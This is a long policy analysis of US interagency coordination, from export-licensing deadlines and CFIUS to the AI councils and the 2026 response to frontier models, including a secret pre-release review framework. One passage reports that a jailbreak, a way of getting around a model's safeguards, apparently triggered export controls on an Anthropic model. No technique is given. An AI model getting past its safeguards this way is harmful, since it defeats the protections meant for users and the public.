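The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI chips. The Defense, Energy and State departments can review any application. BIS's rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, require it to resolve each application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

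BIS has 9 days for its initial review, and the other departments then have 30 days to send a recommendation. A department that wants to deny a license must give reasons and cite the law and the regulation that support them. If a department sends nothing by the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection. This is a default rule, which sets what happens if an agency misses its deadline or the members can't agree. It is older than the current regulation. The export law reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 4609*, which Congress has since largely repealed, gave agencies only 20 days before treating silence as consent.

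If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides alone. Any department that objects to the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs, and finally to the president. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board decide by majority vote. Each appeal has a five-day deadline, and if nobody appeals, the last decision stands.

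Appeals also require more senior signatures as they go up. A mid-level analyst can start a dispute, but an official whose post requires Senate approval must sign the appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any later appeals.

### One disagreement, two routes

Suppose a US company wants to sell AI chips to a data center in a friendly country. Commerce favors the sale, but Defense fears the chips will end up with the Chinese military. The table traces this hypothetical dispute from March 1 through the license procedure, assuming each step takes as long as the rules allow, and through a policy committee with no deadline.

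| Date | Export license procedure | Open-ended committee |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | BIS registers the application | The chair asks for a paper |
| March 10 | BIS refers it to Defense, Energy and State | Staff circulate an outline |
| April 9 | Defense recommends denial, with reasons; Energy sends nothing and so has no objection | Defense asks for more intelligence on the buyer |
| April 23 | The Operating Committee's chair decides to approve | The committee waits for the intelligence |
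| April 28 | Last day for Defense to appeal | Second meeting; the Energy official has no instructions |
| May 9 | The Advisory Committee votes to approve | Staff write a second draft |
| May 14 | Last day for the defense secretary to appeal | Commerce objects to the second draft |
| May 25 | The Review Board votes to approve | Staff write a third draft |
| May 30 | Last day for an appeal to the president | Third meeting; members agree to meet again |

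By May 30, the license procedure has either produced a decision or sent the dispute to the president. The open-ended committee has decided nothing, but Defense has won for now because the company can't ship without a license. An open-ended committee therefore also has a default rule, which is to leave things as they are. If Defense were seeking a new restriction, the same delay would favor Commerce.

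Some questions are still better handled by a committee without a deadline. For example, it is hard to decide whether the United States should sell such chips to a whole region while reviewing one company's application, and a hurried answer could bind policy for years.

The license procedure has also worked much worse in practice than on paper. The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), citing reports to Congress by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in 2023. Its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* gives about 30,500 for 2025 and describes the processing as expeditious.

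Exporters of advanced technology report far longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, 56% of respondents said their applications took more than 180 days on average. The survey had only 31 responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. It is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical application takes, though it is more useful for AI chips.

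Part of the explanation is a gap in the default rule. Defense loses its say if it misses its deadline, but if BIS misses the 90-day limit, the application waits because the regulation doesn't grant the license by default. Several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for sales to China at the last stage until its leaders settled on a policy. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS told its licensing officers to suspend all processing early in 2025, and that the pause lasted months. Staff losses have probably made the delays worse. An opposition senator's letter, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), puts them at roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's workforce.

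Deadlines constrain the departments that advise on an export license much more than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues it. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 47% of companies thought the other export control agencies largely kept to their procedures and timelines, against 30% for BIS. Members of both parties introduced a bill in April 2026 to fix the delays. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* lists the bill's main parts as a 90-day limit, reports to Congress and an audit. BIS already has a 90-day limit. The reports might embarrass it into moving faster, but they would not provide a way to decide overdue applications.

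Automatic approval after 90 days would close the gap, but a foreign military could then get sensitive equipment because an office was short of staff. Sending overdue applications straight to the Operating Committee might be safer, since it would take the decision away from whoever was delaying it but wouldn't presume approval.

Default rules also change agencies' behavior in ways their designers may not intend. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the reviewing departments couldn't easily see all of BIS's information about buyers. Officials admitted that they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute procedure, which required BIS to share more. These disputes took up time that real disagreements might have needed.

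GAO also found that agreements reached in committee were not always carried out. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses even though the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing this for five, explaining that the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. That may have been true, but Defense found out only by chance, while looking up old licenses as precedents.

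### What these committees cost

Their speed depends partly on secrecy. With few exceptions, the law forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a company has filed. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* points out that NSC staff don't need Senate approval and that the public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request White House files. The principals' recorded votes would be excellent evidence of contested decisions, the third step of the five-step test, but outsiders may wait decades to read them.

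There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. Companies would tell CFIUS less if rivals could read it, and officials argue more frankly in private. But secrecy also hides mistakes and favoritism. Some companies in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn where their applications stood, which smaller exporters can't easily do.

Courts provide only a weak check. By law they cannot review a president's decision to block a foreign deal. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not say that Obama's decision was wrong. Export licenses are also largely exempt from the law that companies normally use to challenge agencies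 in court. FSOC's experience with MetLife, however, shows that a body that decides slowly and must justify its numbers to a judge may stop making decisions.

A committee whose legal test is national security will also tend to neglect other aims. CFIUS may consider only security, so it cannot legally weigh a deal's effect on prices or competition. Two of its members, the Treasury and the Trade Representative, usually want investment to go ahead, which moderates this tendency, and the committee doesn't appear from the figures to block every deal it can. The NSC's membership leans further toward security. If the NSC took over AI policy, neither the FTC nor the Labor Department would have a regular seat, and a model's effects on consumers or workers would come up only if someone else raised them.

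Officials can also stretch the word "security" to cover other aims. In the U.S. Steel case, the buyer was from Japan, a close ally, and many critics thought domestic politics mattered more than any military risk. A broader definition lets officials consider jobs and industry, but under a law that allows the government to keep its reasons largely secret.

### Is reviewing an AI model like a CFIUS case?

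A government review of an AI model before its release resembles a CFIUS case. A company plans to act on a certain date and wants to know whether the government will object. Several agencies each hold part of the answer, some of it classified, and they may want different things. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department worries most about dangerous capabilities leaking abroad, while the NSA values the same capabilities for its own work. A deadline and a way to refer the dispute to the president would suit such a disagreement.

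Conditions seem the easiest part of CFIUS to copy. Agencies could allow a developer to release a model on the condition that defenders of critical systems get it first, or that the developer blocks certain uses and reports attempts to get around the block. One agency would then monitor each condition. A safe harbor could also persuade developers to cooperate, but it would need narrow limits because developers change their models after release and users discover new abilities in them.

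The main difference is legal power. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can stop it or undo it after it closes. The review set up by the 2026 order is voluntary, and developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. If the agencies still disagree on day 30, the developer can go ahead, so silence again counts as consent, this time from the whole government.

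CFIUS also has an easier question to answer than agencies reviewing AI models would. It considers what a particular buyer of a particular business might do, and an export license likewise covers a named customer and use. A publicly released model has millions of users, so the agencies would have to judge the model itself and the developer's safeguards, with tests that are still immature. They would have fewer cases, perhaps dozens a year instead of 347, but 120 days might still be too slow.

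How much a missed deadline matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers can reach it only through the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it later, much as a foreign buyer can resell a company. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and no later order will recover every copy. A rule that treats silence as consent might be tolerable for a model that can be withdrawn, but if the weights will be published, it would make more sense to send an unresolved case to someone more senior who has to decide.

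## What did the first US councils on AI accomplish?

The first US coordination bodies for AI lacked CFIUS's power to impose conditions on companies. They worked mainly on federal research and the government's own use of AI, so their results depended on whether agencies carried out the tasks that Congress and presidents had set. Agencies did this badly up to 2022 and much better in 2024. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that several of the bodies were based on.

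### The research committee and its office

The White House created the Select Committee on AI in 2018 under the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body for science policy. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) chairs it with a second official, who changes every year and comes from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) lists the committee's duties, which include writing a strategic plan for AI and proposing a coordinated budget each year.

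In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required an interagency committee on AI, and the White House gave that role to the Select Committee. The act also provided for a secretariat, the National AI Initiative Office, which opened inside OSTP in January 2021 with a director and staff on loan from other agencies.

The committee published an updated research strategy in 2023 but was less reliable on specific tasks. In 2019 Trump ordered a report on how researchers could make better use of cloud computing. The committee delivered it about 16 months late, according to Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. The co-chairs were also supposed to decide which agencies had to follow parts of the 2019 order. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found that OSTP had not told agencies whether they were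 covered. Lawrence and colleagues asked a committee member which agencies were covered but got no answer.

### The bodies of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, created the White House AI Council. The deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and most of the cabinet were members. Its job was to coordinate agencies' AI policies and get the agencies to carry out the order on time. Officials told GAO that the council met every four to six weeks. It published no minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever settled a dispute between its members.

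The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, to convene a Chief AI Officers Council. Each large agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and the council was to coordinate how agencies used AI outside national security systems. It first met on December 12, 2023. OMB itself issued the most important document on agencies' use of AI, a March 2024 memo. It required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and generally to stop using systems that did not meet the memo's standards.

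The AI Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security was only partly a coordination body. The department named its 22 original members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and a few public officials. Under Biden's order, the board was to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework developed with the board. It suggested, for example, that developers check their models for dangerous capabilities and that cloud companies vet their suppliers. The board lost its members ten weeks later, too soon to see whether companies would follow the advice.

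The Commerce Department announced the last of these bodies, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, on November 20, 2024. It brought together the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and health departments under the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It came closest to the kind of council people now want for frontier models, because its members were supposed to develop tests together and jointly assess risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had no statute or executive order of its own and could not require developers to submit models. The administration changed two months after the announcement, before the task force had published any results under its own name.

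### What agencies delivered before 2023

Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford were the first to check systematically whether agencies were doing what AI laws and orders required. They identified 45 requirements in two of Trump's executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence on each one.

Researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had failed to carry out another 16%, and the evidence for the remaining 58% was inconclusive. Missing evidence doesn't prove that an agency did nothing, and the researchers gave agencies the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous tasks. But many of the requirements were to publish a document, and an agency that didn't publish it failed to comply.

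Two of those publishing tasks applied to many agencies. The 2019 order required regulators to post plans describing their legal authority over AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to post a plan, only 5 had done so. The health department's plan identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions, while the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. The 2020 order required agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, but 168 of 220 agencies and subagencies had no entries in one. Many of these were small offices that may have had no AI to report, but 21 of the 37 largest parent agencies had not published an inventory either.

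GAO looked at 23 large civilian agencies a year later and could read documents that the Stanford team could not. It found that 10 had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty had given OMB inventories listing a total of 1,241 current or planned uses of AI, but only five inventories were complete and accurate. The State Department had to remove 15 entries that turned out not to be AI.

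GAO made 35 recommendations to fix these problems. Agencies had carried out four by August 2024 and still only four by July 2025.

### What they delivered under the 2023 order

Biden's order was much longer. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, counted 150 requirements and more than 50 lead agencies or offices. It found that 72% of the requirements had a deadline, nearly always within a year.

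Ninety days after the AI executive order, the White House said agencies had met every deadline so far, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the 21 requirements due by then against evidence other than the White House's fact sheet. It confirmed that agencies had completed 11 and made progress on eight more, but found no conclusive evidence for the other two.

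The success rate for the same 21 tasks is therefore 100% if one trusts the White House, 90% if one counts partial progress, and 52% if one accepts only completed work with public proof. The 52% figure is probably too low, since the order asked for some documents that agencies had good reason to keep secret, such as assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps. The researchers found no evidence outside the fact sheet that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI.

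At 180 days into the executive order, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 due requirements that the White House said were complete. The tracker's last update was in June 2024, so it has little information on the order's final seven months.

In September 2024, GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined. The auditors had no recommendations to make, which was unusual enough that a GAO director pointed it out to reporters, according to MeriTalk. But GAO had picked requirements with clear deliverables due by the end of March 2024, and all of them concerned the government's own management and hiring. Some were also very easy to meet. One was for a board that funds technology projects to "consider" giving priority to AI, which officials said it had done verbally at two meetings. Another was to establish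 the White House AI Council. GAO also gave full credit for a framework on approving cloud-based AI tools that was due in January but came out in late June.

The plans that OMB's March 2024 memo required agencies to publish allow a better comparison with the earlier period. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had posted either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with 12% for the plans under the 2019 order. The two groups of agencies differ somewhat, and a statement that an agency does not use AI is easy to write, but these differences can't explain most of such a large gap.

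The same study suggests that agencies put little effort behind their plans. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Only 14 of the 42 agencies that filed full plans described safeguards and oversight for generative AI.

### Did the deadlines make the difference?

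Orders seem to work better when they assign each task to a named agency with a deadline than when they give general instructions. In Trump's two orders, agencies carried out tasks with deadlines at a higher rate than tasks without them. If the commerce secretary must publish a plan by August, anyone can check whether it was published on time. It is harder to check whether "agencies" have followed an instruction to "prioritize" AI research, because each can say that it has done so or that the instruction was meant for another agency.

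Tasks with deadlines may have less of an advantage than they seem to. A published report is easier to find than a change in priorities, so these tasks can look more successful than open-ended ones even when agencies work equally hard on both. Stanford HAI makes this point, and adds that the short deadlines in Biden's order may reflect work that was already under way. If so, agencies would have found those deadlines easier to meet.

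Agencies also met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. For instance, OMB had to issue guidance by October 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI, but it still had not done so when GAO reported in December 2023. The delay held up other agencies, which were supposed to publish plans by April 2022 for following the guidance.

Biden's 2023 order gave OMB much the same task as the 2020 act, with a limit of 150 days, and OMB issued the guidance on day 150. Both the act and the order set a deadline and made one office responsible, so the deadline alone can't explain why OMB met this one. But by 2023 the president wanted the guidance, and his deputy chief of staff was chairing regular meetings to check on progress. The White House had also promised the public a list of what agencies had finished. Nobody close to the president seems to have pressed OMB in the same way over the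 2020 act.

ChatGPT had also come out in between and made AI a priority for officials who had barely thought about it in 2021, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to the White House AI Council. Stanford HAI credits clearer tasks and reporting requirements, along with public scrutiny, including hearings that Congress held after the first Stanford study. Its researchers have an interest in believing that their tracker helped, but agencies do have more reason to post the document if they know someone will check their websites.

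Most of the completed tasks were reports, guidance, hiring measures or new committees, which belong to the second step of the five-step test. OMB's guidance went further because it bound the agencies, though only in their own use of AI. The order's clearest demand on AI developers was that they report on their most powerful models. The authority for that demand came from an older law, the Defense Production Act, not from any power of the councils.

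### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of others. His administration argued that it placed unnecessary government control on AI companies, which would slow innovation and cause the United States to lose its lead. Three days later, Trump signed an order calling for AI free of "ideological bias". *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, praises Trump for repealing "burdensome Biden-era regulations" and diversity requirements.

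Defenders of the order replied that it had placed few direct burdens on companies. The Stanford count supports them, since all 150 requirements in it were tasks for federal bodies. But some of those tasks prepared for guidance or rules that companies would later have had to follow, and by imposing the reporting duty, the government showed it was willing to use emergency economic powers on AI developers. The administration's objection was stronger as a prediction of where the order would lead than as a description of its effects by January 2025.

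The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its AI board and the Cyber Safety Review Board in the same memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready. The department abolished the AI board in March instead of appointing replacements. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cited an order on shrinking the bureaucracy, not the revocation of Biden's AI order.

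GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists ten bodies that still had a role in federal AI policy that September. The table shows its findings and what happened to the other bodies.

| Body | Legal basis | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Select Committee on AI | White House charter, revised to fit the 2020 act | Still listed |
| National AI Initiative Office | 2020 act | Still listed |
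| White House AI Council | Biden's 2023 order | Lost its legal basis; not listed |
| Chief AI Officers Council | Biden's 2023 order; since April 2025, an OMB memo | OMB had to convene it again by July 2025 |
| TRAINS task force | Commerce Department decision | Not listed |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Biden's 2023 order | Members dismissed in January; abolished in March |

TRAINS may still have been open even though it wasn't on GAO's list, because GAO searched laws and executive orders for such bodies and the task force was based on neither. The bodies on the list may not have been active. GAO described what each was supposed to do, and officials from OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors.

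The Chief AI Officers Council probably survived because the new Trump administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and a network of officials responsible for AI could help with that. Its new basis, an OMB memo, is hardly more secure than the old one, since a future OMB director could easily withdraw the memo.

### What stayed in use

Revoking a president's order does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under their own legal powers. Trump's second order therefore told senior advisers to review the work done under Biden's order and have agencies suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy.

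Much survived that review. OMB replaced its March 2024 guidance in April 2025, but the new version kept chief AI officers and still required agencies to test AI with serious effects on people before using it. Under Biden's order, the personnel office had let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual competitive process. Mahmood (2026) notes that this authority runs through 2028 and that agencies often use it. Agencies also kept publishing inventories of their AI, as Congress had required in 2022. A Brookings study summarized by Digital Government Hub (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, five times as many as in 2023. Part of that increase must reflect better reporting.

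Work on the dangers of frontier models was more vulnerable because much of it depended on continued White House support. Some of it came back later. The Congressional Research Service observes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on AI security resemble tasks in the order he had revoked, although the emphasis had shifted from making AI safe to protecting AI and the country's networks from attack. By then, the White House council that had pressed agencies to complete such tasks had been gone for more than a year.

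Establishing the council by statute would not have guaranteed results, as the missed deadlines in the 2020 act show. Still, people on both sides of the argument over Biden's order now want some of these arrangements written into statute. Mahmood asks Congress to do this for the network of chief AI officers and for CAISI, partly to protect CAISI's current mission from "political turnover". In December 2025, Congress ordered by statute the creation of one newer body, the Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee.

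## Who coordinated the US response to advanced AI in 2026, and what came of it?

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House no longer had a council that pressed agencies to act on AI. Several powerful officials tried to lead the response at once, and they took almost two months to agree on an order that the president would sign.

### The spring dispute

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the most active official. In April he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, joined meetings with Anthropic. But coordinating cyber policy was formally the job of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office (ONCD) Congress had created for that purpose.

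Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, cites Politico's reporting that Bessent pushed for an executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on risks to infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross had told the Senate that he lacked a "technical background in cyber", though a range of cybersecurity professionals had supported his appointment. Horizon says Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. Both accounts could be right, since his office could have drafted an order that Bessent had pushed for. Some cyber experts also thought the alarm over Mythos was premature, which was a reason for caution.

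The draft order would have told agencies to help vulnerable organizations prepare for AI-assisted attacks and set up a government review of the most capable models before release. Trump withdrew it hours before he was due to sign it, on May 21 according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Frazier says Trump reportedly did so at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told him that the leading developers were already letting the government test their models and that the order might slow American companies when their lead over China was narrow. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance about the withdrawal, and an industry representative called the process "a mess".

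Sacks's argument about testing had some basis, because the leading developers did have voluntary agreements with CAISI. But he made his case after the agencies had finished their work, so they had no chance to answer it. In the NSC's committees, an official who disliked the draft would have had to object while the other departments could still respond. This draft didn't depend on those committees, and Horizon reports that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it.

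Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 12 days after the withdrawal. Frazier's article, published the same day, still described the order as on hold. The revised order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Accounts differ on whether the earlier version would have made review mandatory, but the final one made it voluntary, as Wiles reportedly favored.

### Several leads and no chair

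The order gave tasks to named officials and told them whom to consult, rather than creating a council. The Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA shared the lead on frontier models. They had to consult the president's science adviser, ONCD and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI.

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the NSA director alone determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the other officials. For everything else the three officials share, the order names no one to break a tie and sets no consequence for a missed deadline.

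### Commerce acts first

The Commerce Department, which had almost no part in the order, took the first forceful action. On June 12, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. The models became unavailable to Americans too, probably because Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the models returned on July 1, after the government had worked with Anthropic on their security.

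Commerce could stop a particular model quickly because Congress had already given it power over exports. Treasury, the NSA and CISA had most of the seats in the new interagency process, but none of them had a comparable power over a developer. Commerce acted ten days after Trump signed the order, while the other agencies had until August 1 just to decide which models to worry about.

Outsiders don't know how much of this Commerce decided on its own. A department seems unlikely to take a leading American product off the market without asking the White House, and most accounts treat the decision as the administration's. The decision was a single-agency action in the sense that it needed only one agency's legal authority.

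Acting so quickly had drawbacks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision, but Commerce had no formal test or agreed threshold for judging the jailbreak. Customers got no warning. The Pentagon had also been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year, so it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about the model or wanted to punish the company.

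A working council could have agreed on a test before the emergency and made Commerce explain its actions to the Treasury, which was then trying to persuade developers to volunteer their models. But the council might also have spent June discussing the jailbreak while anyone could use it. It would probably be best for agencies to agree on the threshold in advance and for one of them to apply it. The executive order was supposed to produce something like that agreement, but the agencies had barely started.

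### A request that was hard to refuse

The export action also changed how voluntary cooperation worked. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave the company the "green light" on July 8 for a wider launch. OpenAI launched the model the next day, so the request delayed general access by 13 days.

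The center, a left-leaning research organization, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that together these steps amount to licensing. The center opposes this president on most things, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also wrote of a "de facto licensing regime". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration.

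According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a mandatory permit would need a statute behind it, the order invokes none, and courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose a permit without one. But a developer that agrees to a request has no requirement to challenge. The administration therefore got much of the effect of a permit from OpenAI without having to defend one in court.

The coordinated part of the policy was voluntary, and it probably worked better because one agency, acting outside the process, had just shown what it could do to a company, which is an awkward result for anyone designing a council. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have answered the same request without the June 12 action. It had cooperated with government testing before and may have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

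### What the agencies delivered

The order's own deadlines came in July and August. The table uses the due dates that the Congressional Research Service calculated.

| Task | Lead | Due | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Prioritize the defense of military information systems | Defense | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
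| Issue binding directives for civilian networks and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 | Announced July 14 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Unconfirmed |
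| Develop a classified benchmark and a threshold for covered models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | August 1 | Unconfirmed; contents classified |
| Design a voluntary framework for access before release | Treasury, NSA, CISA | August 1 | Finished on time, according to the White House; unpublished |
| Prioritize prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | Justice | No date | Ongoing |

An agency may have completed a task that is "unconfirmed." The Center for American Progress calls the framework the "final action required" by the order, which would imply that agencies had finished everything else, but it gives no evidence about the smaller tasks. Some of those tasks are also so loosely worded that almost any action would satisfy them. The Pentagon, for instance, had 30 days to "prioritize" its own cyber defense by taking "appropriate" action.

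The Biden administration published lists of the tasks it considered complete, so researchers at Stanford could check them, but nobody can check most of this order that way.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse is the task with the most visible result. The White House named it Gold Eagle and announced it on July 14, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a note by the law firm K&L Gates. The order only told the Treasury to "form" the clearinghouse by July 2, so officials may have met that deadline and announced it later. Either way, 12 days is a short delay for a joint project of several agencies.

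AI models can find software flaws far faster than people can fix them, and several companies and agencies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is supposed to collect the reports, check them, cut duplicate scanning and tell defenders which flaws to fix first. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it had "already begun" to take in and rank vulnerabilities, using existing legal authorities and resources.

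However, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Protecting this data matters a great deal because attackers would want a list of unfixed flaws in important software. The government already supports two public catalogs of known flaws, so Gold Eagle could add to the duplication it was meant to reduce.

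Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first, which would be useful to a small utility that cannot fix everything at once. Judging the program properly would require knowing how many flaws it has received, how many of them companies have fixed, and how long the fixes took. The launch statement contained no such figures.

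### The framework that few people have read

The order asked for a framework that would let developers find out whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. The deadline was August 1. On August 3, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say the same about the benchmark.

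Other reports suggest the framework may not have been complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived for a briefing on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the text at that briefing as the "current draft" and could not establish whether it was final. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement anyway.

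What outsiders know of its contents comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these main points:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer does not publish its weights. It must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework clearly defines neither of these terms.
- Various officials carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
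- During the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

AI companies use their unreleased models internally, so if the limits on access cover the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks they might, a company that kept this promise would lose the use of its best model for up to a month. Proposals for AI oversight have often neglected internal use, although OpenAI's July breach of another company, Hugging Face, partly involved an unreleased model.

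The shared review looks like a product of negative coordination. The NSA and CAISI both wanted a part in testing, and having nobody in charge takes nothing away from either agency. But it also leaves developers with no single official to ask for an answer, and no particular person or agency to blame if the 30 days pass without an answer.

Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because they are the hardest to withdraw once released. The framework also doesn't cover the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American review would never have covered those companies, and it might have slowed American open models without slowing their Chinese rivals. Nolan found that some open developers were unhappy with the exemption, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

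#### Reasons for the secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. There is a fair argument for keeping the threshold secret too, since a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

That is a weak reason to withhold rules that companies are supposed to follow. A developer that missed the briefing can't sensibly decide whether to volunteer. Early access to a powerful model is also valuable, and without published criteria nobody can check whether the government picked trusted partners for their role in defending networks or for their connections. The Center for American Progress imagines only one political party getting a model before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but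 secrecy would make it hard to detect.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records and then sued several agencies for them (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government produced 132 pages within two weeks. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In September, CBS News confirmed that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

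### The Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn the government had a clearinghouse, a secret framework and an export control precedent, but it was still nobody's job to connect them. At the end of September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on policing their own work. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named as part of his effort to rebrand AI as "super intelligence".

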